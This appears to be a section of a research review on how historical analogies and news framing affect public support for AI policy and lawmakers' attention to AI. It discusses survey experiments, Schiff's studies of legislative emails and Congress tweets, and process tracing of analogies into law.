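Blair and colleagues ran their three experiments between April 2023 and June 2024, with 1,166, 1,809 and 1,469 Americans. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 and what the president had decided to do. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan, and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants also read that he justified it by citing Munich. In other scenarios, the president blockades a Chinese base in Panama and cites the Cuban missile crisis, or intervenes in Myanmar to protect the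 Rohingya minority and cites the war in Bosnia.

On average, the analogies raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with a version in which he gave no reason. They raised people's opinion of the president's qualities, such as his competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points, about twice as much. They also raised the expected chance of success by 7.8 points and the belief that the benefits would exceed the costs by 5.8. Some of the main effect may therefore have come from the president seeming better informed. A columnist who compares AI with drugs may gain readers' respect in the same way, but that respect won't necessarily increase support for a bill that somebody else wrote.

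Two analogies had no significant effect. In a scenario about Iran's nuclear program, the president cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine-American War as a warning against trying to overthrow the government, then ordered a limited strike. Blair and colleagues think these analogies failed because they were arguments against overthrowing the government and didn't directly support a limited strike. Similarly, a writer who compares AI to electricity to argue against licensing AI models might weaken support for licenses without increasing support for better cyberdefenses.

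The third experiment compared an analogy with other grounds for the same argument, a control that most studies lack. In three versions of the Taiwan scenario, the president gave almost the same reason, that China was expansionist and that giving in would embolden it. He based this on Munich, on his gut feeling, or on advice from experts at the Defense and State Departments. The analogy was more persuasive than the gut feeling, but Blair and colleagues could not distinguish its effect from that of the expert advice. With four groups of perhaps 370 people each, they could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points, so either the analogy or the expert advice might still be somewhat more persuasive. But nothing in the results suggests that historical analogies are especially persuasive. A reporter who replaced one with a good explanation from an expert would probably lose little persuasive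 effect.

Ghilani and colleagues made the analogy much harder to notice. Their participants first read about Versailles or Munich, supposedly to help evaluate texts for future research. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they read a fake newspaper article that described the American approach to the nuclear agreement with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. If participants applied the historical lesson on their own, those who had read about Versailles should have been more pessimistic about an uncompromising policy, and those who had read about Munich more pessimistic about a conciliatory one.

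Participants estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear program for peaceful or military purposes, and their answers were scored from −100 to 100, with higher scores meaning peaceful use was more likely. In the first study, of 132 mostly Belgian students, people who had read about Versailles gave an average score of 8 when the United States was conciliatory and −12 when it was uncompromising. Those who had read about Munich gave scores about 4 points higher when the United States was uncompromising. But in a repeat with 392 British adults, the lesson made no difference to the average score, and an uncompromising policy lowered scores by 6 or 7 points whichever lesson people had read.

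Across all four studies, the effect was d = −0.08, meaning that a matching lesson made predictions more pessimistic by 8 percent of a standard deviation. Among people whose knowledge of the current situation was one standard deviation below average, it was −0.24. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, these effects would be shifts of roughly 4 and 12 percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 would take about 2,450 people per group, but the researchers had planned the first study to detect an effect several times larger.

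These figures measure what people expected to happen, which only partly determines what they want a government to do. Participants in the first study also rated their approval of the American policy on a seven-point scale. Their average approval was less than 0.2 points lower when the policy matched the bad precedent, and with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

The two teams' results differ on who is easiest to influence. Ghilani and colleagues discovered by accident that readers' knowledge mattered, then predicted this effect in their later studies. Blair and colleagues tested a range of differences between people and found that almost none mattered. They had more participants, but they also had the president state the analogy explicitly, so readers could hardly miss it, however much they knew. Perhaps knowledge matters mainly when readers have to make the connection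 themselves.

### Experiments on AI

No published experiment seems to have compared how the nuclear bomb, medicines, internet and electricity analogies affect views of AI policy. There isn't a good test of even one of them against a plain argument. Researchers have instead tested warnings, promises and metaphors, and the results at least show how easily opinions about AI change.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 Americans, came closest to the bomb analogy. One chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes an experiment on the "arms race" between the two countries. One group read no article. The others read a short one containing one of these messages:

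- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then gave an opinion on two policies, investing more in military AI and working hard to cooperate with China. The message quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 percent according to Zhang and Dafoe, but did not noticeably raise support for cooperation. Neither of the other two messages, including a similar warning from Hawking, had a clear effect on either policy. Testing three messages on two policies required six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, the probability of at least one false positive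 would be roughly one in four.

Before the messages, every participant, including those in the control group, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows the effect of reading more about the comparison when people already have it in mind, not the effect of the phrase itself. To test the phrase, Zhang and Dafoe would have had to tell some participants about an "arms race" and others about "competition".

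Zhang and Dafoe's most useful finding may be that many people didn't see a conflict between the two policies. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero (−0.05, *Appendix C*). An analogy that raises support for racing therefore won't necessarily reduce support for a treaty, so a survey needs to ask about both. Zhang and Dafoe suggest explaining the trade-off in future messages, for example by saying that investing in military AI will make cooperation less likely.

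Most analogies in newspapers take up only a sentence or two. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested texts of that length in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans. Some respondents read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, which the researchers call a "social progress" frame. Others read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, which they call a "Pandora's box" frame. Neither text mentioned Pandora or any past event.

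Support for developing and funding AI, and for not banning it, averaged 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one (d = 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence, who averaged 2.50. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves. But support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the frightening sentence with images of killer machines from films, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the hopeful one with pictures of Siri and Alexa. Editors concerned about the effect of an analogy such as "Oppenheimer" might therefore also consider the photograph that accompanies it.

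Both experiments had about 500 people per text. If a message changed support by 3 points on an evenly divided question, an experiment of that size would detect the change only about 16 percent of the time, and only when chance had inflated the estimate to more than 6 points, over twice the true change.

Longer texts change readers' views more. In May 2024, another team gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, covering jobs, health care, safety and education. The article on risks raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits had no detectable effect. Both articles changed people's support for developing AI, and the one on risks again had the larger effect.

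The researchers created an avoidable problem by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter that couldn't apply to the control group because it had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the other two. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed beforehand. Comparing the two articles with each other is safer, since both groups went through the same filter.

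In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) asked about more specific policies. They showed 2,142 Americans either no text or a short one on how AI helps or harms the environment, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was about 42 in the control group. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant, although the summary at the front of the paper lists lower support for regulation among the results. The 5.4-point increase was statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which looks for a change in the predicted direction.

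The same positive text, which described how AI saves energy in buildings, raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, and there was little doubt about that result. Opinion changed most where the text directly concerned the policy, as in Blair and colleagues' scenarios. Who delivered the message made little difference, so readers may not care much whether a warning about AI comes from a scientist or the reporter.

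In both the mock-article experiment and this one, a text devoted entirely to AI's harms raised support for regulation by only about 3 percent of the scale's length, so a passing mention of the atomic bomb is unlikely to do more. A single clause about drug approval could still have a larger effect on support for drug-style approval, since it names the policy.

### Metaphors and human-sounding machines

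The FrameWorks Institute, a communications research group, ran the largest set of experiments on comparisons for AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three surveys of 7,867 American adults, conducted in 2022 and 2023. The researchers tested several ways of explaining bias in AI, including the metaphor that AI "amplifies" the bias in its data. In the first survey, some participants read only a definition of AI and others read the same definition with the metaphor, so the researchers could separate the metaphor's effect from the definition's.

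The questions are a good model for other studies of analogies. Participants rated proposals such as requiring federal approval of training data, letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, and ordering two independent audits of data sources. They also read that some of the policies might raise taxes, which makes it harder to support every proposal.

FrameWorks Institute recommends the amplification and echo metaphors because they improved people's understanding that AI can be biased and cause harm. In its recommendations, it doesn't report that either metaphor increased support for a policy in the surveys. In interviews, people who had heard the amplification metaphor started talking about regulation and training for programmers, but raising a problem in an interview invites such answers. A comparison can evidently teach readers something about AI without changing what they want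 the government to do, which may be the better result for a reporter.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of wording. The researchers edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. Only one version used anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person. For example, where that version had a sentence about nobody understanding how language models "think", the other had one about nobody understanding the mechanisms behind the models. Participants read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after.

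The wording made little or no difference to participants' views on responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. This allows more confidence in the finding than an ordinary significance test, which can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. When they combined the data for both technologies, the Bayes factors favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

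Another group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace human workers mostly stayed the same. This result doesn't show that the nuclear analogy changed their views, because the comparison was one sentence among much other alarming material, and no group read the same articles without it. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

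Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style. A historical analogy has some of both. "As powerful as the bomb" mostly adds intensity, while readers learn from "as one must for a new drug" that a society already requires approval for something dangerous. If substance does matter more, the second kind of analogy should affect policy views more than the first, but nobody has tested that either.

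### An experiment on the four analogies

The same method of paired texts would work for the four families. Each analogy needs a matching text that gives the same reason without the history, and every participant should answer questions about all the policies, not only the one their text suggests.

| Analogy | Policy that it should favor |
|---|---|
| Bomb | International inspectors check the largest AI data centers |
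| Medicines | A government agency must approve a model before its release |
| Internet | Companies release models freely, and courts deal with harm under existing law |
| Electricity | Government pays for training, and each industry's regulator sets rules for use |

The internet row is for a text whose lesson is that light rules brought growth. A text about regret over social media would need its own row, because it should lower support for light rules.

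The pattern of answers would be more informative than any single number. If the bomb analogy raised support for inspectors but not for approval by a domestic agency, readers would seem to be drawing an inference from nuclear history. If it raised support for every kind of control equally, it would probably just be frightening readers, and any frightening sentence could have the same effect. Existing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't combine several analogies with several policies.

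Four analogies, four partners and a story alone make nine groups. The study would need 6,444 people to detect differences of 7.4 points, or 39,204 to detect differences of 3 points. At the $2.50 each that FrameWorks paid people for a short pilot survey, the participants would cost about $16,000 or $98,000. A team with less money could test one analogy properly, and medicines would be a good choice because the policy it suggests is easy to put into a question. But support for government tests of AI was already so high in the Program for Public Consultation's survey that it may not be able to rise much. A question about approval that also mentions months of delay would leave more room for opinion to change and be closer to the choice legislators face.

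## Testing whether coverage moves lawmakers' attention

News coverage may draw lawmakers' attention to AI even if it leaves readers' policy views unchanged. Researchers can test for this effect by randomizing what reaches lawmakers or by checking whether lawmakers talk more about AI in weeks when newspapers cover it more. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, did both in one dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

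### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, also at Purdue, ran a field experiment in late 2021, which they report in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, practically all of them. Every email invited the office to a webinar about AI. The rest of the message varied at random and contained one of the following:

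- *A narrative.* One story described growing competition between the United States and China. Another described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had misidentified.
- *Expert information.* These emails gave neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- *The sender's background.* These emails, the control group, only described the think tank and linked to its website.

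Each kind of content came in two frames, which made six emails in all. One frame stressed economic and geopolitical competition, and the other stressed AI's social and ethical effects. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it in December.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. (Schiff and Schiff give 30 percent for narratives in a later summary for a London School of Economics blog.) These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, the figures would be 128 for expert information and 134 for narratives. With about 2,430 offices receiving each kind of content, the margin of error on that difference of six would be about plus or minus 19. The finding that narratives worked as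 well as expert information therefore means that the experiment didn't detect a difference, and either could be somewhat better.

Some of the increase over the control group may come from what the link offered rather than from how the email described AI, because a busy aide has more reason to click on a fact sheet about AI than on the home page of an unfamiliar organization. Comparing narratives with expert information is fairer, since both came with something to read about AI.

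The frame made no clear difference in either party. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, who had expected economic arguments to do better because so much policy discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The researchers couldn't assign those conditions at random, and better-staffed offices may have engaged more simply because someone was available to read the email.

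A click shows that someone in the office was curious, but not that the legislator saw the material, agreed with it or mentioned it to a colleague. Some email security programs also open links automatically to check them. Unless researchers remove those clicks, they make real differences between groups look smaller in percentage terms. Even a legislator who reads a story carefully may react against it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

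None of the emails was a news story, and the narratives weren't historical analogies. Robert Williams's arrest is an example of harm from AI itself, so readers don't have to compare AI with something from another period. The experiment does show that a story can get a legislative office to look further into a technical subject. A reporter might get the same result by likening AI to thalidomide, but also by explaining plainly what an AI model can do.

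### Three sets of messages, 2017 to 2019

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied coverage more directly, using messages from the public, Congress and the media from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected the public's tweets with the hashtag #AI and every New York Times article containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". He also searched about 1.1 million tweets from 612 members of Congress and found 1,477 about AI, or roughly one in 750. More than half of the members never tweeted about AI.

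Schiff then used word lists to identify three frames in the messages. The innovation frame covers economic growth and industry. The ethics frame covers subjects such as bias, accountability and safety. The competition frame covers rivalry between countries, especially with China. A message counted toward a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's list, so it could count toward all three.

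| Source | Messages about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Congress members' tweets | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The Times figures are so high partly because a long article is much more likely than a tweet to contain a listed word. The CSET study's narrower search found 105 competition articles in the Times over nine years, while Schiff's found 3,957 in three. Since 90 percent of the Times articles counted as innovation, the weekly count of innovation articles must be almost the same as that of all AI articles. An association between Times innovation coverage and Congress is therefore mostly an association with Times coverage of AI in general.

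The ethics frame appeared in almost none of the tweets about AI by members of Congress at the start of 2017, but in about half by the end of 2019. The competition frame rose from almost none to about a quarter over the same period.

### The same week and the weeks after

Two series that both rise over three years will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff's main model, a regression with ARIMA errors, deals with this by comparing changes from week to week. (ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average.) In its simplest form it is

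Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁ = β(Nₜ − Nₜ₋₁) + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁,

where C is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week t, N is the number of Times articles, e is whatever the model can't explain, and θ lets part of last week's surprise carry over into this week. If β is positive, Congress tends to tweet more about AI in weeks when the Times publishes more.

| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress per week | Usual number per week | Increase | p-value |
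|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 0.87 | 6.66 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | 0.41 | 2.28 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | 0.27 | 1.98 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.736 |

Each row shows the change associated with a rise of one standard deviation in Times coverage, which is about the typical gap between a week's coverage and the average. For all AI messages, the change was less than one additional tweet a week from all of Congress. The percentage increase also depends on the baseline. The 1,477 tweets average about 9.4 a week over three years, not 6.66, and 0.87 more would be a 9 percent increase on that baseline.

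Only the results for all messages and for innovation are statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimate for ethics is about as large as the one for all messages but less certain, so it doesn't show that Congress ignored ethics coverage. The competition estimate is close to zero, but members tweeted about competition less than once a week. With so little data, the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly 20 percent to a rise of about 25 percent, so the estimate isn't evidence that stories about an AI race have no effect on Congress.

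A one-standard-deviation rise in tweets from Congress was also associated with 8.5 percent more AI articles in the Times. Public tweets were more strongly associated with tweets from Congress than Times articles were, at 22.4 percent.

Because the ARIMA model compares messages within the same week, it can't show whether the Times or Congress moved first. Schiff therefore also used vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each group's messages from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. For Congress, with P for public tweets, the equation is

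Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Nₜ₋₁ + c₂Nₜ₋₂ + d₁Pₜ₋₁ + d₂Pₜ₋₂ + eₜ.

Schiff used similar equations for the Times and the public to trace what usually followed an unexpected surge in attention from one group. A surge in public tweets preceded more tweets from Congress, and the public accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. The Times's effect was smaller and became borderline, with a confidence interval that included zero. So the evidence that newspaper coverage precedes attention in Congress is weaker than the 13 percent figure suggests.

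### Why timing is not proof of cause

The same event may have prompted both the coverage and the tweets. In February 2019, for example, President Trump signed an order creating the American AI Initiative, which gave reporters and members of Congress a reason to write about AI in the same week. Members could have posted the same tweets even if a newspaper had skipped the story. Comparing tweets with coverage from earlier weeks helps, but not if reporters simply react faster than politicians. Schiff warns against reading the ARIMA results as causal for this reason, and notes that the models leave out elections and dramatic events.

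Schiff included the Times mainly as a stand-in for the national mood, so the study wasn't designed to isolate what journalists contribute. His "public" consists of people who add #AI to their tweets, and they are more interested in the subject than most voters. A 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues found that the general public did not lead Congress's attention but that more attentive groups did to some extent. Schiff presents his result as partly contradicting theirs, but the two are quite compatible if #AI users are an attentive group.

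A better test would randomize the news coverage. In a study published in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to run stories on a chosen subject in one of two weeks, picked at random. The stories increased public discussion of the subject on social media. The researchers did not measure what lawmakers did, but a similar experiment could track legislators' statements and randomize whether the stories contained a historical analogy.

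Schiff's data don't separate analogies from the rest of the coverage. An article on AI and economic growth counts as innovation whether or not it compares AI to electricity or the internet. If the Times does influence Congress, news of a new model may matter much more than the comparison a reporter uses to explain the model.

Which news outlet a lawmaker follows may matter as well. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from a research center at New York University, summarizes an analysis of more than 122 million tweets on many issues from 2018 and 2021. State legislators responded to their constituents, especially politically engaged partisans, and to members of Congress. State and local media had a moderate influence, while national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial influence. If this pattern holds for AI, a comparison in a state capital's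 newspaper is more likely to reach a state legislator than the same comparison on cable television, unless a member of Congress repeats it.

### Who speaks to legislators, and in what terms

Legislators also hear about AI directly from witnesses and officials. *International AI Narratives Research*, a talk at Cambridge (Stone, 2024), describes a study of more than 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the material came from legislative committees, where every group in the study except the public speaks in front of lawmakers. The public's words came from social media comments on the proceedings.

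| Speakers | Main frames |
|---|---|
| Companies | Race |
| Civil servants | Journey |
| Legislators | War, journey, machine |
| Presidents, prime ministers and other leaders | Building, journey, war |
| Advocates and academics | War, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| The public | War, myth, machine, transaction |

Stone argues that describing AI as a race implies that the prize is worth winning and the contest has already begun. Rules can keep the race fair, but nobody asks whether to run. As an example, Stone cites Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke of companies racing to be first and called for audits at regular "checkpoints". Civil servants talk about the steps and milestones of a journey without saying where it leads. Stone thinks legislators therefore hear much the same message from officials and companies, although only the companies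 have named a goal.

Stone also thinks advocates' talk of war backfires. A war needs an enemy, and advocates name technology companies, their executives or AI itself. People who find none of these convincing choose a foreign power, usually China, and then want their own country's companies to win.

Stone offers this explanation without testing how legislators or the public responded, and doesn't report in the talk how often each group used each frame. Stone supports the general claim about metaphors with the beast-and-virus experiment on crime, but doesn't mention the failed attempts to reproduce it. The closest evidence on AI, an experiment by Zhang and Dafoe, doesn't favor the argument about war. One warning about an AI arms race reduced support for military investment, and the other had no clear effect.

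*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) defined its frames by sorting 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into themes and checking them against 82 earlier studies, which produced a list of 49 frames. Other researchers can reuse the list, but most of its categories are too broad to identify a historical analogy. For example, "race" covers both a vague remark about staying ahead and a call for a new Manhattan Project.

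Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that senators took up three ideas common among industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' success protects American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2023 that the company's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change, but in July Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

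The order of events doesn't always fit this account. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, who told senators in September 2023 that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach also quotes Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image that May, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Both could have picked it up from the news, or from decades of people saying it about nuclear weapons.

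Blumenthal used a historical analogy of his own in July, when he said that a pause in AI development wouldn't happen because the country was in a gold rush like the one in the Wild West. Leach treats this as an example of the belief that AI is inevitable. But Blumenthal also complained that the gold rush had no rules and few people to enforce the law. His comparison therefore implied both that a pause was unrealistic and that regulation was overdue, and a count of frames would probably miss one of those implications.

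### After ChatGPT

Both of Schiff's studies use data from before ChatGPT's release, and no published study appears to have repeated either one. The results may not carry over, because the amount of coverage has changed so much. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the news sites in its sample published an average of 132 AI articles a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month afterwards. One more article may alert a legislator to AI when the subject is rarely in the news, but it probably changes little when AI is covered every day. The choice of comparison could then matter more, because the issue already has everyone's attention. This is speculation, but it is a good reason not to apply the 13 percent figure to 2026.

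Party politics may have changed too. In the 2021 experiment, ethical and economic framing did equally well with both parties. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) examines the period from 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms, for lessons about cooperation between the parties. If AI has since become a more partisan issue, a legislator's response to an email may depend more on who sent it.

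The closest study from after ChatGPT's release, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), examined 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies wrote 15, and politicians wrote 14. The researchers conclude that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate. Their figures show who wrote the articles, but not whether any politician paid attention to them, and ministers can change AI policy without writing opinion articles.

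Researchers could repeat Schiff's study, counting analogies instead of frames in news stories and lawmakers' statements. The release of the film *Oppenheimer* on July 21, 2023, offers a useful test because its studio had set the date long before ChatGPT existed. If news about AI were the only reason lawmakers compared it to the atomic bomb, the film's release should not have changed how often they did so. Researchers would have to compare the bomb analogy with the other three, since a Senate hearing on AI four days after the release would have increased analogies of every kind.

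## Tracing an analogy into law

Suppose a senator compares AI with the atomic bomb in March and votes for an AI bill in June. The comparison may have changed the vote, but so may the senator's party, a lobbyist or an accident in May. The senator may also have wanted the bill all along and used the comparison to explain why. Process tracing can sometimes distinguish these possibilities, because each would leave different evidence.

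An analogy changed a law if the law would have been different without it, for example because the drafters copied a policy instrument from the historical case. If lawmakers would have passed the same text anyway, the analogy only justified it.

### Where to look

| Evidence | The analogy probably changed the law | The analogy probably only justified it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The comparison came before the clause | The clause was already in an older bill or agency plan |
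| Drafts | The clause changed to fit the past case | Only the preamble or the press release changed |
| Hearing records | Members asked questions that follow from the comparison, then changed position | Members used it in prepared remarks, with their position already public |
| Who introduced it | An outsider, whom the drafters later cited | The bill's sponsor, or a company that wanted the bill |
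| Rival explanations | Members broke with their party or with lobbyists in the direction the analogy suggests | Party, lobbying or a recent event predicts the outcome just as well |

Timing is the easiest way to check whether a comparison produced a clause, and the best way to rule it out. A comparison that first appeared after the clause can't have produced it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this kind of check a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass it to survive but gains little by passing. He calls evidence a "smoking gun" if finding it strongly supports an explanation but not finding it means little. A memo in which a drafter wrote "we took this step from drug law" would be a smoking gun, but most drafters never write such a memo.

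### What one clue is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a clue should move an opinion. The numbers here are invented. A researcher starts with a 20 percent probability that an analogy changed a law. She thinks the analogy would appear in the law's text with probability 0.6 if it mattered, and with probability 0.2 if it was only rhetoric. She then finds it in the text:

P(mattered | in the text) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 percent.

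Out of 100 such laws, the analogy would have mattered in 20, and 12 of those would mention it. It would have been rhetoric in the other 80, and 16 of those would mention it too. So the analogy would have mattered in 12 of the 28 laws that mention it. Finding a mention therefore raises the probability that the analogy mattered from 20 percent to about 43 percent. If the researcher had found no mention, the probability would have dropped to 11 percent.

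A drafter's memo would be stronger evidence. If the chance of finding one were 30 percent when the analogy mattered and 3 percent when it didn't, finding one would raise the probability that the analogy mattered from 43 percent to 88 percent, while finding none would lower it only to 35 percent. These figures assume that the memo and the text are independent evidence. If the same aide wrote both to please the same senator, the memo would add less.

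Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI laws, but some evidence supports starting with low estimates. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) coded 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government collected between 2016 and 2020. Broad statements about ethics were common but often led to no specific policy. Concerns such as privacy did better than inequality, perhaps because officials believed a technical fix existed. An analogy that comes with a ready-made policy instrument, as the medicines analogy does, may have a similar advantage over one that only conveys alarm.

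### Death sentences and a court case

Two cases from outside AI show what stronger evidence looks like. Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun, in *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence*, connect the fall in American death sentences to a change in news coverage. Reporters had long covered the death penalty mainly as a moral and legal question, but from the 1990s they increasingly wrote about innocent people on death row. An earlier overview of the project, *The Discovery of Innocence* (2006), reports that courts imposed 314 death sentences in 1994, when about 80 percent of Americans supported the death penalty for murder. By 2005 the yearly number had fallen by more than half.

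Murder also fell, which is the obvious rival explanation. In a chapter on public opinion, Baumgartner and colleagues therefore compare the homicide rate with the net tone of coverage, the balance of stories favorable and unfavorable to the death penalty. Both strongly affected public support, but tone appears to explain the recent shifts better. Early stories also encouraged law clinics and student projects to look for more wrongful convictions, and the cases they found became new stories.

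The path from newspaper to policy is unusually easy to see in Illinois. The Chicago Tribune published a series on failures in the state's capital cases in November 1999, and Governor George Ryan halted executions two months later. When he emptied death row in 2003, he mentioned the series and named its reporters. But Illinois had already freed 13 people from death row when Ryan halted executions, and he might have acted on those cases without the newspaper.

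Analogies probably affect law less than the coverage in this study affected sentencing. The reporters supplied new facts about real prisoners, whereas a comparison with Hiroshima gives lawmakers no new fact about AI. Jurors are also ordinary news readers who hand down most death sentences themselves, but a bill has to get past committees, party leaders and a president to become law.

The court's opinion in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) contains evidence of an analogy's influence on law. The Communications Decency Act had made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online. American courts let the government restrict broadcasters more than newspapers, so the case depended heavily on whether the internet was more like broadcasting or newspapers. The government relied partly on a 1978 decision that allowed regulators to penalize a radio station for an afternoon broadcast of a comedian's swearing.

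Justice John Paul Stevens reviewed three reasons for treating broadcasting differently: regulators had supervised it from early on, frequencies were scarce, and programs reached people at home without warning. None of these applied to the internet, where almost anyone could publish and users seldom came across indecent material by accident. Stevens compared the person online to a pamphleteer and a town crier, and the Court judged the law by the strict standard that protects print. His reasoning is close to Gentner's test of an analogy, since he checked whether the relations that justified the old rule also held for the internet, rather than whether the internet resembled television on the surface.

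The comparison clearly affected the standard, but it is less clear that it decided the case, because the law was also vague and covered a great deal of speech between adults. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor used a third comparison, with zoning laws that keep adult shops away from children, and still found most of the ban unconstitutional. The strict standard later helped defeat Congress's narrower second attempt. In June 2025 the Court applied a more lenient standard to a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, partly because the internet had changed so much.

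Journalism played a smaller part than people at the time might have guessed. The Senate approved the indecency ban on June 14, 1995, by 84 votes to 16, before Time magazine's "Cyberporn" cover reached newsstands in late June. The cover article was based on a study that critics soon discredited, and a senator put the article into the Congressional Record. It came too late to affect the Senate vote, but it may have affected later negotiations with the House.

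### A black box in Idaho

*How new issues become polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, similarly traces early state AI laws, using votes, testimony and speeches. Its Idaho case shows how a comparison can enter a debate halfway through. A 2019 bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. A Republican opponent denied that it was biased, and a representative of defense lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem".

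The bill's backers then changed their argument. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, an industry group, complained about trade secrets and "black box technology". The sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, closed by telling the committee that it needed, at a minimum, to see inside the black box. The bill narrowly made it out of committee. It passed unanimously after an amendment removed the requirement to prove that the tools were free of bias but kept public access to their documentation.

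The same method works for "black box", although it is a metaphor rather than a historical analogy. The phrase came before the amendment, and the final text matches it, so it passes the timing test. But the sponsor needed votes and was losing some over bias. The bail industry also had a reason to burden software that could replace cash bail. Most likely, the sponsor had to compromise to get the votes, and the metaphor gave both sides an acceptable way to describe the compromise.

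Across the laws they traced, the subject of the debate and the strength of the rules tell a fairly consistent story:

| Law | Main subject of the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, pretrial software | Transparency, after supporters dropped bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, video job interviews | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment on hiring | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
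| Colorado 2021, insurance | Racial discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | Bipartisan |

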